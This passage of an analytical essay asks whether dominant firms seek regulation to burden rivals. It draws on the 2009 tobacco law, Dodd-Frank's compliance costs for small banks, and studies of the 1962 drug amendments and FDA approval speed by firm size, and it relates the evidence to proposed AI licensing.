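Philip Morris could not get the bill passed by itself. In 2001 it supported the Davis bill and a similar one by Senator Bill Frist, and both failed. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids called the Davis bill a sham. The 2004 bill was the first supported by both the company and the main health organizations, including the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association. Testifying for a later version, the Campaign's executive director, Bill Corr, said that tobacco was the country's most dangerous consumer product and the only one that no federal agency oversaw for health and safety.

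This is close to Yandle's coalition of Baptists and bootleggers, except that here the two sides negotiated directly. The health groups also gained a good deal, including changes to warnings, "light" cigarettes and state powers.

Some health experts thought the health groups had conceded too much. Glantz and colleagues object that the FDA must consider technical feasibility and the risk of a black market before it sets a standard, which gives companies grounds to sue. They also object to three non-voting seats for manufacturers and growers on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. In their view, the health groups negotiated the basic terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and should have asked for more after the 2008 election.

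Glantz and colleagues also write that even a perfect law would benefit Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market, which the company led. If that is true, we can't judge whether a tobacco law is good or bad by whether Philip Morris gained from it. Their stronger objections are to particular provisions, and these objections would apply even if no company led the market.

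### Barker's case for capture

Barker makes the fullest argument that the bill was regulatory capture. He wrote about H.R. 1108, an earlier version that failed in Congress, and compared Philip Morris with the railroads of the 1880s. Railroad managers came to see federal regulation as inevitable, supported it in principle and worked to shape the details. In his account, the resulting Interstate Commerce Commission helped the railroads while satisfying the public.

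He points to two features of the tobacco bill. The first is its list of things the FDA must consider before setting a product standard. If the agency ordered a 50 percent cut in nicotine, Philip Morris could argue in court that smokers would turn to the black market or smoke more to compensate, and the bill would require judges to take those arguments seriously. Even if the company lost, long lawsuits could discourage the agency from trying again.

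The second is a two-year deadline for the FDA to write standards for reduced-risk products. Philip Morris had spent $350 million on a research center and had invested more in such products than its competitors had. A Citigroup analyst thought this lead had prompted the company to seek regulation. This motive does involve rivals, but it comes from an outside observer, and the company's own files don't confirm it. By the analyst's account, the company also hoped to win with a better product, which is different from burdening its rivals.

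Barker concedes that there is "no smoking gun" in the bill. Philip Morris needed the health groups, so an obvious gift to the company could not have passed. He reasons that the company must have expected a net gain, since otherwise it would have been lobbying for lower profits. That is plausible, but a gain can come from fewer lawsuits, a better reputation or a higher share price without harming competitors. His claim that regulation would keep new companies out of the market relies on Stigler's general theory, and he cites no company document for it. He calls the split in the industry "a mystery".

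He gives good evidence that Philip Morris influenced the legislation, but his evidence that this influence defeated the law's purpose is a forecast about lawsuits and a weak agency, made before the FDA had any power over tobacco. The final law also lacked a protection the industry had treated as essential, one that would stop the FDA from making cigarettes unacceptable to adult smokers.

### The banks and Dodd-Frank

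The largest banks did not campaign for Dodd-Frank the way Philip Morris campaigned for the tobacco law. In 2009 and 2010 they accepted some parts, such as a procedure for closing a failed giant bank. But they and their trade associations fought many of the parts that would cost them most, including a separate consumer agency, limits on speculative trading, and a provision that would have pushed some derivatives trading out of insured banks. The American Bankers Association, which has large and small members, opposed the bill.

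The Independent Community Bankers of America, the association for small banks, bargained for its own members. It disliked the consumer agency too, but banks with no more than $10 billion in assets won an exemption from the agency's regular examinations. They still had to follow its rules. The association also wanted large banks to pay more of the cost of deposit insurance, and the Act did this by basing premiums roughly on a bank's total liabilities instead of its domestic deposits. Small banks may still have found the law expensive, but their lobbyists won concessions that the largest banks did not get.

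The largest banks kept fighting the Act after it passed. In December 2014 Congress repealed most of the derivatives provision. The repeal's wording closely followed an earlier House bill, and *The New York Times* had reported in 2013 that Citigroup's lobbyists drafted much of that bill.

Critics who call Dodd-Frank a gift to big banks often quote two chief executives. Lloyd Blankfein of Goldman Sachs told an investor conference in February 2015 that tougher regulatory and technology requirements had raised the barriers to entry in banking higher than at any other time in modern history. The remark attributed to Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase comes second-hand from a Citigroup analyst who had met him. The analyst wrote in early 2013 that Dimon expected the new rules to widen the bank's "moat" by making it harder for smaller players to enter the business.

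Both remarks came years after the law passed, so they are poor evidence of what either bank wanted in 2010. They fit the pattern Viscusi saw among large textile firms, which stopped objecting to a rule once they had paid to comply with it. The speakers were also addressing investors, who like to hear that a cost has an advantage. The remarks do support the separate claim that heavy regulation can protect large banks, whoever asked for it.

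### The drug makers in 1902, 1962 and 1992

The best example of drug companies welcoming a license is the Biologics Control Act of 1902, which required makers of vaccines and antitoxins to hold a federal license and accept inspections. Congress passed it after contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St. Louis in 1901. Historians report that large producers such as Parke-Davis and H. K. Mulford supported it. They had a legitimate reason to, since the deaths had damaged trust in all such products, and they also stood to gain because small makers would find the standards harder to meet. Commercial firms also competed with public laboratories like the one at the St. Louis health department, which had made the contaminated antitoxin.

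In 1962 the drug industry was mostly on the defensive. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association fought hardest against Kefauver's plans for patents and prices. That June, its lawyers joined a private meeting with government officials and Senate staff that weakened the bill, and Kefauver denounced the meeting on the Senate floor. The association did not ask for the efficacy requirement, but it seems to have sought a standard of proof its members could accept more than the requirement's outright defeat. After the law passed, the association and 37 manufacturers sued over an FDA rule that made them print a drug's generic name every time the brand name appeared on a label. The case reached the Supreme Court in 1967.

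Thirty years later the industry did support a change in the approval system. For much of the 1980s drug companies had resisted paying fees to the FDA, partly because they feared the money would replace the agency's public funding. They accepted fees in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 once the money would pay for additional reviewers and the FDA committed to deadlines. Small companies without a product on the market paid a reduced fee. The companies were paying for faster decisions under a system they already had to use, so their support in 1992 is weak evidence of who wanted the system in the first place.

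### Grading incumbent support

| Law | Did the dominant firms back it? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco control law, 2009 | Yes. The market leader lobbied for it for years, while the next two companies opposed it. | Strong on the leader's support and its concern for its reputation. Weak on any plan to raise rivals' costs. |
| Dodd-Frank, 2010 | Mostly no. The largest banks accepted some parts and fought the costliest ones. | Good on public positions. The remarks about barriers to entry came later. |
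| Drug amendments, 1962 | No. The manufacturers' association worked to weaken the bill and accepted some form of efficacy rule. | Moderate. The association's exact position on efficacy is less clear than its position on patents and prices. |

Of the three laws, only the tobacco law is a good precedent for a dominant company asking for regulation. Anyone who cites Dodd-Frank or the 1962 amendments against AI licensing has to rely on what those laws did to smaller firms.

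## Surveys and accounts: what compliance costs small banks

Surveys consistently show that small banks spend a bigger share of their budgets on compliance than larger banks do. It is much harder to tell how much of that cost came from Dodd-Frank, or how many small banks disappeared because of the law.

### How researchers measure the cost

US banks file quarterly financial statements known as Call Reports. These show what a bank spends on salaries, lawyers and so on, but they have no separate line for compliance, so researchers ask bankers to estimate how much they spend on it.

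The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of the state officials who license and supervise banks, has surveyed bankers about compliance costs every year since 2015. Each year between 370 and 606 bankers, representing about one US bank in ten, estimated how much of their spending in five categories went on compliance. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025), by the association's chief economist, uses the ten surveys up to 2024. Siems matched each answer to the bank's Call Report, divided the banks into four equal groups by assets, and compared the smallest group with the largest. In 2024 banks in the smallest group had less than $188 million in assets, and those in the largest had more than $922 million.

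Averaged over the ten surveys, these were the shares that went on compliance:

| Type of expense | Smallest quarter of banks | Largest quarter of banks | Years with a significant gap (5 percent level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 13% | 8% | 10 of 10 |
| Data processing | 20% | 12% | 10 of 10 |
| Accounting and auditing | 45% | 33% | 9 of 10 |
| Consulting | 55% | 26% | 10 of 10 |
| Legal | 22% | 19% | 1 of 10 |

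Each percentage is a share of one type of expense, so the rows can't be added. The widest gap is in consulting, but banks spend far more on staff, so the personnel gap probably costs small banks more. Siems and Ross's summary for the Conference, in *Too Small to Scale*, overstates the personnel gap. It puts compliance at more than a fifth of both data processing and personnel expenses at the smallest banks, but the personnel figure never rose above 15.5 percent.

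The survey covers only community banks, so its results compare very small banks with somewhat larger ones and can't show how either group compares with a bank like JPMorgan Chase.

### Lower in dollars, higher as a share

An earlier survey by the same association asked bankers for their compliance costs in dollars. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) analyzed the answers of 469 banks for 2014. It compared these costs with noninterest expense, which is everything a bank spends except interest.

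| | Banks with under $100 million in assets | Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average compliance cost | $163,800 | $1.8 million |
| Share of noninterest expense | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| Share spent on compliance staff alone | 5.3% | 1.8% |

The larger bank pays about 11 times as much for compliance, but its total noninterest expense, calculated from the percentages, is roughly 33 times as large (about $62 million, compared with about $1.9 million). The burden is therefore regressive, meaning that compliance takes a bigger share of the smaller bank's spending.

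If compliance were a purely fixed cost, like the flat fee in the earlier example, both banks would pay the same dollar amount. If it grew in proportion to size, both would pay the same percentage. The survey figures fall between these two cases.

Staffing explains much of the pattern. According to Hoskins and Labonte, a bank with about $100 million in assets has 25 employees on average, and a bank with $1 billion has 214. The smaller bank spends about $100,000 a year on compliance staff, which is one or two people's pay, and it can't easily hire someone for only a fraction of a full-time job.

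The St. Louis Fed found no sign that larger banks spend less because they comply less carefully. It checked the confidential ratings that supervisors give to each bank's management, and the share of top-rated banks tended to rise with size.

Bankers also have a reason to exaggerate their compliance costs, because they want lighter rules. The St. Louis Fed acknowledges this risk in a footnote. It also left out banks that reported no compliance spending, which may have raised its averages. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors isn't a neutral publisher either, since Siems and Ross use the results to argue for simpler rules and less frequent examinations.

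Exaggeration would affect the level of the estimates more than the gap between small and large banks, unless the smallest banks exaggerate the most. That is somewhat less likely because legal costs vary little with bank size in either survey, and a banker who was inflating everything would probably have inflated those too. The gap is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

### What Dodd-Frank added

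Neither survey shows how much of the cost came from Dodd-Frank. Bankers estimated the cost of all regulation together, including anti-money-laundering rules decades older than the Act, and there are no comparable estimates from before 2010.

The Act imposes fewer requirements on small banks. Banks with under $10 billion in assets are exempt from the consumer bureau's regular examinations and from the Act's cap on debit card fees. The strictest standards originally began at $50 billion, and in 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion for most purposes. Hoskins and Labonte conclude that if small banks are overburdened compared with large ones, it is because they have less capacity to comply, not because the rules are stricter for them.

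Even when a small bank is exempt from a new rule, someone there has to read the rule to find out. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many small banks, counted 157 new rules and programs that applied to community banks between 2008 and 2019, or one every 28 days (cited in Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, 2026). Many of these were unrelated to Dodd-Frank.

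Some researchers estimate the Act's own effect by comparing banks' expenses before and after it. *Costs of Compliance With the Dodd-Frank Act* (Hogan 2019), a brief for Rice University's Baker Institute, summarizes a study that Hogan and Scott Burns published in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*. They estimate that noninterest expenses across the banking system rose by $64.5 billion a year after 2010, with a range of $58.7 billion to $86.1 billion. Large banks accounted for most of the increase, but expenses rose by a larger percentage at banks with under $10 billion in assets.

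Hogan and Burns also found that spending on outside services such as lawyers jumped once, soon after the Act passed. Salaries rose more gradually, in line with the number of restrictions in federal banking rules, which grew from 28,875 in 2009 to 53,974 in 2016. This is consistent with banks first hiring advisers to prepare, then hiring staff as each rule took effect.

There are several reasons for caution about the total:

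- It covers all noninterest expenses, and some of the increase may have nothing to do with compliance. At small banks, about $3.85 billion of the roughly $5.3 billion increase in non-salary costs falls under "other".
- The increases that look most like compliance are modest. Small banks spent about $180 million a year more on auditing and consulting combined. Divided among the 6,400 or so banks of that size, this is about $28,000 each.
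- Large banks' legal fees rose by $12.4 billion a year, which probably includes lawsuits over mortgages from before the crisis.
- The Act applied to the whole industry at once, so there was no unaffected group of banks to compare.

In a 2016 study that Siems summarizes, Ken Cyree followed banking companies with under $5 billion in assets from 1991 to 2014 and looked for changes after three major laws. The changes were clearest after Dodd-Frank, when these companies earned less on their assets, made fewer loans per employee, and employed more people at higher total cost. But growth was also slow and interest rates were very low in those years, which can reduce profits and lending without any new rules.

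The other is a survey of small banks by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, a research group that generally favors less regulation. *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* (McCord, Prescott and Sablik, 2015) reports that the typical bank in that survey went from one compliance employee to two in the three years after the Act. More than 80 percent of the bankers thought their compliance costs had risen by over 5 percent.

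Banks' accounts show no such jump. McCord and colleagues report that noninterest expense as a share of assets did not change significantly between 2007 and 2013 at banks with under $1 billion in assets. Jones and colleagues find that the ratio fell at community banks after the recession and later rose, but stayed below its historical level. McCord and colleagues point out that banks may have cut other costs at the same time, which would hide an increase in compliance spending. Dodd-Frank probably did raise small banks' costs, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

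### Fewer banks, and almost no new ones

Small banks were disappearing long before 2010. The number of US banks with under $100 million in assets fell from about 14,000 in 1984 to 1,872 in 2014. Over the same period, the share of the industry's assets held by banks with more than $10 billion rose from less than 30 percent to more than 80 percent.

Deregulation caused much of the decline in the number of banks. For most of US history, banks could not open branches in other states, and some states restricted branches even within their own borders. These limits kept thousands of small banks in business. States began to relax them in the 1970s, and Congress removed most of the rest in 1994. The number of independent banks fell from over 12,000 in 1980 to under 7,000 in 2000, as stronger banks bought weaker ones.

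The decline may have sped up after Dodd-Frank. Marshall Lux and Robert Greene calculated in a 2015 paper for Harvard's Kennedy School that community banks lost market share almost twice as fast after mid-2010 as in the four years before. Critics of the Act often cite this result, but the timing alone doesn't show that the Act caused the faster decline, because low interest rates and new technology were also affecting small banks in those years.

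The clearest change after the crisis was that people almost stopped opening banks. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that the number of banks fell by 14 percent between 2007 and 2013, although banks were failing or merging at about the usual rate. When they simulated new banks opening at the earlier rate, the number fell by 269 instead of the actual 836, so the lack of new banks explains about two-thirds of the decline. The only new bank in 2013 was the Bank of Bird-in-Hand, which opened to serve the Amish community in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Its founders said the application took much longer and went into more detail than in the past.

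The formation of new banks is the part of the banking record most relevant to AI licensing, because a new bank needs permission before it can open. In 2009, before Dodd-Frank, the FDIC began subjecting new banks to higher capital requirements and more frequent examinations for their first seven years, up from three. It returned to three years in 2016, but very few new banks opened afterward.

In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), Federal Reserve economists Adams and Gramlich tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of the weak economy. They used data on every US county from 1976 to 2013 to model how population, income, interest rates and major banking laws affected how many new banks opened. Low interest rates hurt new banks more than established ones because new banks have no older loans still earning higher rates and keep more of their money in short-term assets.

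Their model predicts 136 new banks for 2006, close to the actual 145. They then changed one thing at a time:

- With the economy and interest rates of 2013, but no other change since the crisis, the model predicts 34 new banks, a fall of 75 percent.
- With the economy of 2006, plus whatever else changed in 2010, it predicts 9, a fall of about 94 percent.

The two percentages add up to more than 100 because the same person can have several reasons not to open a bank. The weak economy reduces the number of newcomers to 25 percent of what it would have been, and the other changes leave about 6 percent of those, or roughly two banks.

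Regulation may therefore explain more or less than the remaining 25 percent of the decline. Adams and Gramlich say that regulation alone could have caused anything from none of the decline to nearly all of it. "Whatever else changed in 2010" includes Dodd-Frank, but also interest rates near zero and a greater fear of risk. Existing banks also opened far fewer branches in new areas at about the same time, which suggests other causes, since rules that apply only to new banks can't explain that.

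McCord and colleagues, writing for the Richmond Fed, doubted that the economy was the main reason so few new banks were opening. Community banks' net interest income (what they earn on loans after paying for their funds) was about as high as in the recovery after 2001, when many more banks opened. The researchers also noted that the Adams and Gramlich model would still predict almost no new banks if the economy returned to its 2006 condition.

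Later events support these doubts. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to more than 5 percent between March 2022 and July 2023, and community banks' income rose, but only nine new banks opened in 2023. An average of fewer than seven opened each year from 2010 to 2024, compared with 185 a year from 1960 to 2006.

Jones and colleagues, of the Kansas City Fed, think technology is the main reason. Online banking lets a large bank serve a town without opening a branch there, so there is less room for a local newcomer. Their model uses national figures for each year from 1960 to 2023 and predicts 182 new banks in an average year. They then raised each factor by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies:

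| Factor | Change in the number of new banks |
|---|---|
| Business investment in information technology | −88 |
| Capital that new banks start with | −57 |
| Pages in the *Federal Register*, where US agencies publish rules | −34 |

Jones and colleagues use both starting capital and *Federal Register* pages as measures of regulation. Because the effects of the two multiply, raising both would reduce the number of new banks by about 80, nearly as much as technology does. Technology investment has also grown fairly steadily, so the model may attribute to it the effects of other things that built up gradually, including regulation. The page count is also a crude measure because it covers every industry.

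Even so, the model suggests that deregulation would do little to revive the formation of new banks. Under 2023 conditions, easing both kinds of regulation by one standard deviation would add about 13 banks a year according to one passage of the article, and five or six according to its conclusion.

The Federal Reserve, itself a bank regulator, published all of these studies of new banks except Lux and Greene's, which is a reason to read them critically. But they aren't simply a defense of regulation, because the economists disagree with one another, and Adams and Gramlich leave open the possibility that regulation caused most of the decline in new banks.

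### Do mid-sized firms pay the most?

Research on other industries suggests that compliance doesn't always burden the smallest firms most. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) measures compliance costs from government data on jobs and wages, rather than by asking firms about their burden. The data cover about 1.2 million US workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The study combines them with a database of the tasks in each occupation, and classifies 829 of 19,636 tasks as related to regulation. It uses this classification to estimate how much of each job consists of compliance, and then how much of each firm's wage bill pays for it. Its cautious estimate is that compliance officers spend 34 percent of their working time on regulatory tasks.

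The average firm spends 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance under the study's strictest definition, and 3.33 percent under a broader one that includes taxes. The share rises with firm size up to about 500 employees, then falls. At the peak it is about 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest. The published version by Trebbi and Zhang in the *Review of Financial Studies* gives the same figures. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published a summary.

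Trebbi and colleagues give two reasons for the pattern. Many rules exempt small firms, so costs rise as a growing firm loses its exemptions. Above about 500 employees, fixed costs matter more, because a large firm can assign compliance work to specialists and spread their pay over a bigger business. They found no evidence that uneven enforcement contributed to it.

Their measure also avoids a problem with the method Hogan and Burns used, which counts restrictive words such as "must" and "shall" in the rules. Trebbi and colleagues found that this count rose for oil and gas producers after a 2005 law exempted them from some environmental rules, while compliance work at those firms fell.

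Within finance, too, the compliance burden rises with firm size and then falls, which is hard to reconcile with the bank surveys. Most banks in the Siems study have far fewer than 500 employees. Trebbi and colleagues would expect the burden to rise with size in that range, but the bankers report that it falls.

The studies may conflict partly because they count different things. Finance includes many firms that are not banks. Trebbi and colleagues also leave out work that firms buy from outside, such as audits and consulting, where the smallest banks report some of their widest cost gaps with larger banks. They defend this by citing a 2006 survey of the securities industry, in which outside advisers made up only 2.8 percent of compliance costs, but small banks may rely on advisers more than securities firms do. Their method also assumes that people with the same job title do the same amount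 of compliance work. At a bank with 25 employees, the person who approves loans may also do all the compliance work. They tested this assumption with 14 million job advertisements and still found that mid-sized firms asked for the most compliance skills, although an advertisement may not list all of a job's duties.

The bankers' estimates are more direct for small banks, even if they are somewhat inflated, but Trebbi and colleagues have better data for the economy as a whole. If they are right, a size exemption protects the smallest firms but can leave the heaviest burden on those that have just outgrown it. AI laws that use revenue thresholds could have the same effect. Trebbi and colleagues don't separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which may matter most to a company that hasn't started yet.

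### A burden nobody needed to plan

The banking evidence gives some support to what critics of AI licensing say about the effects of regulation. Compliance takes a larger share of a small bank's budget than of a large bank's, and regulation may have discouraged people from opening banks, although estimates of the size of that second effect vary enormously.

These surveys and accounts provide very little evidence about large banks' motives. Employing even one compliance officer costs enough to explain much of the heavier burden that small banks report. If AI licensing cost small developers more, that alone would not show that large developers had designed it to do so.

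## Statistical comparisons: drug approval and firm size

The 1962 drug amendments are easier to study than Dodd-Frank because Britain did not adopt the same rule at the same time. Economists could compare American drug research with research under Britain's lighter regulation, but they had no similar comparison for American banks.

### The fall in new drugs

New chemical entities are drugs containing a single chemical that nobody has sold as a medicine before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman tried to estimate how much of this fall the amendments caused.

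Peltzman estimated how many new drugs there would have been without the amendments. He assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect a bigger market, and he used past prescriptions and spending on doctors to predict the market's size. He fitted this relationship to data from 1948 to 1962 and applied it to later years. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, roughly 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

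Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been selling useless drugs with exaggerated claims, doctors would eventually have noticed. Sales of pre-1962 drugs should therefore have fallen faster than sales of later drugs, which the FDA had checked for efficacy. He found almost no difference between the two.

He also looked at buyers and reviewers who should have been better at judging drugs. One year after their introduction, new drugs from 1960 to 1962 had 5.6 percent of sales in their categories in hospitals, where expert committees often choose the drugs, and 14 percent elsewhere. By the fourth year, the hospital share had risen to 11.8 percent, close to the 13.6 percent elsewhere, so hospitals seem to have been slower to adopt the new drugs rather than better at avoiding bad ones.

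The American Medical Association's drug reviews were less favorable to Peltzman's argument. Using these reviews, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 as ineffective or as poor value compared with an alternative, and 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. He still thought the savings were too small to make up for the useful drugs that patients never got.

He estimated the yearly effects on consumers, as of 1970:

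- a loss of $300 million to $400 million from the missing drugs;
- a saving of at most $100 million to $150 million on ineffective drugs, and less than half that if doctors gradually stopped prescribing them;
- a cost of about $50 million from higher prices, because established drugs had fewer new competitors.

Together these were like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on the $5 billion Americans spent on prescription drugs. One would expect these higher prices from a rule that protects established companies. But Peltzman thought the amendments were hard to explain as a disguised cartel, even though they had not hurt drug producers.

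Peltzman's estimate of the missing drugs has a serious weakness. New drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Using only 15 years of data, his model attributes that earlier fall to market conditions and the later shortfall to regulation. It doesn't account for how much was left for scientists to discover, so it counts any other change after 1962 as an effect of the law. The article also leaves out drug safety, which was the reason Congress acted when it did.

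### Britain as a comparison

FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt gave Congress another explanation for the decline. He said doctors already had many good drugs, so there was less left to find. He pointed out that new drugs were also becoming rarer in England, France and Germany. Others thought that the thalidomide disaster had made companies and doctors more cautious, or that better safety tests had made research more expensive.

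The economist Martin Baily tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of the exhaustion of research opportunities. He measured exhaustion by the number of new drugs in earlier years, on the theory that each discovery leaves fewer for later. Both factors seemed to matter in his data, which ended in 1969. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), added five more years of data, and the effect of exhaustion disappeared. This suggests that Baily's measure was unreliable, though it does not prove that opportunities were plentiful.

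They used Britain as a control. British companies also did a lot of research, so any worldwide shortage of discoveries should have affected them too. Thalidomide had harmed British families, so caution should have increased there at least as much as in the United States. In 1963 Britain began reviewing drugs for safety before they went on sale, but it did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971.

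Grabowski and colleagues measured research productivity as the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in a country per million 1963 dollars of research spending. They assumed that spending leads to a new drug about five years later.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

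Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity had fallen only as fast as Britain's, it would have been about 0.082 in the later period, roughly twice the actual figure. On this comparison, the amendments doubled the cost of a new drug and something that affected both countries nearly tripled it, so Schmidt was partly right.

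A more detailed analysis gave similar results. The researchers assumed that, without the amendments, American productivity would have declined by 15 percent a year after 1960, as Britain's did. The rest of the American decline implied that regulation had raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 2.3. When they measured regulation by the FDA's average approval time, which rose from 7 months to 27, the factor was about 1.9. Allowing for longer development times reduced both figures slightly.

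The study deliberately uses assumptions that would make the effect of regulation look smaller. Britain's rules became stricter in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to satisfy the FDA. Both probably reduced British productivity, but the study attributes none of the British decline before 1971 to regulation. After Britain introduced its efficacy rule in 1971, productivity there fell faster, which is also consistent with the theory that regulation reduces productivity.

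The main problem is that the British figures cover only two years before the amendments, so the result could be misleading if 1960 and 1961 were unusual in either country. The comparison also can't rule out that American companies reacted more strongly to thalidomide than British ones did. It is still better evidence than Peltzman's forecast, because only factors that affect the two countries differently can distort the result.

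More recent evidence on medical devices supports the same conclusion. A study summarized by the Cato Institute examined types of device that the FDA had moved from its strictest regulatory class to a moderate one. Patent filings and FDA submissions for these devices rose by 200 percent compared with control groups. The FDA may have relaxed its rules for devices that were already promising, and devices differ from drugs, but the result weakens the claim that approval requirements have little effect on innovation.

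### Which companies kept innovating

A rule can double the cost of a new drug without favoring any company. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977) looked at which companies introduced the new drugs that still came out, to see whether large companies did better. It valued each drug by its sales in its first three full years.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
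|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of the value of new drugs | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

More than half of the innovating companies dropped out, and the four largest doubled their share of innovation. This change came only in the second five-year period after the amendments. It could also depend on a few very successful products, because the figures for 1967 to 1971 cover only 76 drugs.

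Grabowski and Vernon thought that large companies could better bear the higher costs and risks, and that multinationals had a further advantage because they could sell a drug abroad while they waited for the FDA. In 1960–62, two-thirds of the American discoveries introduced in Britain had gone on sale in the United States first. By 1972–74, about two-thirds reached the United States later or had not reached it. US law prohibited the export of drugs that the FDA had not approved, so a company needed a foreign factory to sell a drug abroad before approval. All eight leading innovators had plants in at least eight foreign countries.

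### Thomas on small and large firms

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) gives the strongest evidence that drug regulation hurt small companies and helped large ones. Lacy Glenn Thomas had worked on the British comparison and was one of the two economists behind the phrase "predation through regulation". He estimated the effects of FDA regulation separately for companies of different sizes, measured by their research spending. He again used British productivity trends to account for changes unrelated to the FDA.

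His statistical method, maximum quasi-likelihood, is useful for counts such as the number of drugs a company introduces. A researcher has to specify how much the counts vary around their average, but not the exact shape of their distribution. This helps when many companies introduce no new drugs in most years and a few introduce several.

Thomas found that FDA regulation caused "devastating reductions in research productivity" at smaller American companies. The largest companies had only moderate reductions, and their sales rose because they faced less competition. He concluded that they had apparently benefited overall, since the extra sales more than made up for the lost productivity.

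This resembles the earlier worked example, in which a rule raises the leader's costs but raises its rival's costs by much more. It is also a fuller test than a compliance survey because it includes both the large companies' losses and their gains.

The result depends on two steps, the first of which is using Britain to estimate what would have happened to American companies without the FDA's rules. If drug research was starting to require bigger laboratories and more specialized staff, small companies would have fallen behind under any regulator, and an overall British trend might not show this.

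The second step, showing that large companies gained sales, is harder because it requires estimating how much business they would have lost to drugs that nobody developed. Grabowski and Vernon's sales figures show no obvious gain, since the four largest companies had about the same market share in 1967–71 as in 1957–61. That does not disprove the finding. When fewer new drugs appear, customers stay with old ones for longer, and this effect could take more than a decade to show. Profits can also rise while market share stays the same. But the losses of small companies are better established than the gains of large ones.

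Even if both parts are right, they do not show that large companies planned the result. The manufacturers' association had worked to weaken the 1962 bill.

### How a neutral regulator can favor large firms

Stigler advised economists to infer the real purpose of a regulation from its effects. By that reasoning, a law that helps large drug companies is probably one they wanted. Carpenter disagrees, and his model shows how an agency with no wish to favor large companies can still approve their drugs faster.

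In the model, if the FDA approves a harmful drug, it can withdraw the drug later but can't easily repair its reputation. Waiting gives the agency more information, so it approves a drug only when the expected benefits exceed both the expected harm and the value of learning more. Early in a review, when the agency knows little, a drug has to look very safe to win approval. The agency becomes less demanding as its uncertainty falls.

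This favors companies the agency already knows. Part of the uncertainty about a drug is uncertainty about its maker, such as how carefully the company runs its trials and factories. The agency learns something about a company from each application, and large companies submit more of them.

A simplified example shows the effect. Variance is a standard measure of uncertainty. Suppose the variance for drugs in general is 1 and an unknown company adds another 1. In Carpenter's formula, the company's part falls to 1/(1 + M) after M approved drugs, if it has no other applications under review. For a company with four approved drugs it is 0.2. The agency therefore starts with a variance of 2 for the newcomer's drug and 1.2 for the established company's drug. After t months of review, the remaining variance is

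1 / (1/V + t/n)

where V is the starting variance and n measures how much chance affects the trial results. If n is 12 and the agency waits until the variance has fallen to 0.5, the newcomer waits 18 months and the established company waits 14. In the full model the agency also considers how dangerous the drug appears, so there is no single level of uncertainty at which it always approves. But the established company keeps its head start. It can even be faster with a somewhat worse safety record than average, because the agency at least knows what to expect.

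Pressure from patients also favors companies that enter a market early. People with an untreated disease have a strong reason to press the FDA to approve a drug, and Carpenter assumes that they stop once they have one that works for them. If the first drug for a disease helps half the patients, an equally good second drug can help only half of those who remain, or a quarter of the original group. The agency then has less reason to hurry, so the second drug takes longer to approve. This benefits large companies if they tend to enter new markets first, as Carpenter thinks they do.

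Delay also does more damage to a small company. A company with many products can wait another year for income from a new one, but a start-up may run out of money.

The model does not show that the FDA is neutral. Carpenter also allows for political influence and finds that it further increases the advantage of entering a market early. The model takes the flow of applications as given, so it can explain why the FDA treats applicants differently but not why a small company gives up before applying. Much of the loss in innovation probably occurs at that stage.

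### The test on 766 drugs

Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested these ideas on 766 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Most earlier studies had included only approved drugs, which hides much of the large companies' advantage. When the researchers also included drugs that had not been approved, the estimated effect of company size on review time more than doubled.

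After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved over 40 percent of the drugs from companies with more than $13.4 billion in sales, but only 15 percent of those from small companies. The statistical model implied a difference in review time of about two years between a company with no sales and the largest company in the data.

The researchers then added other information to see how much of the size effect remained:

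- The number of drugs a company had already submitted explained about 30 percent of the effect.
- Taking account of mergers as well brought the explained share to around 50 percent. Companies that had merged got faster approvals, possibly because the FDA knew both of the original companies.
- Differences in how well patients had organized, and in how much attention the news media gave their disease, explained another 15 to 20 percent.

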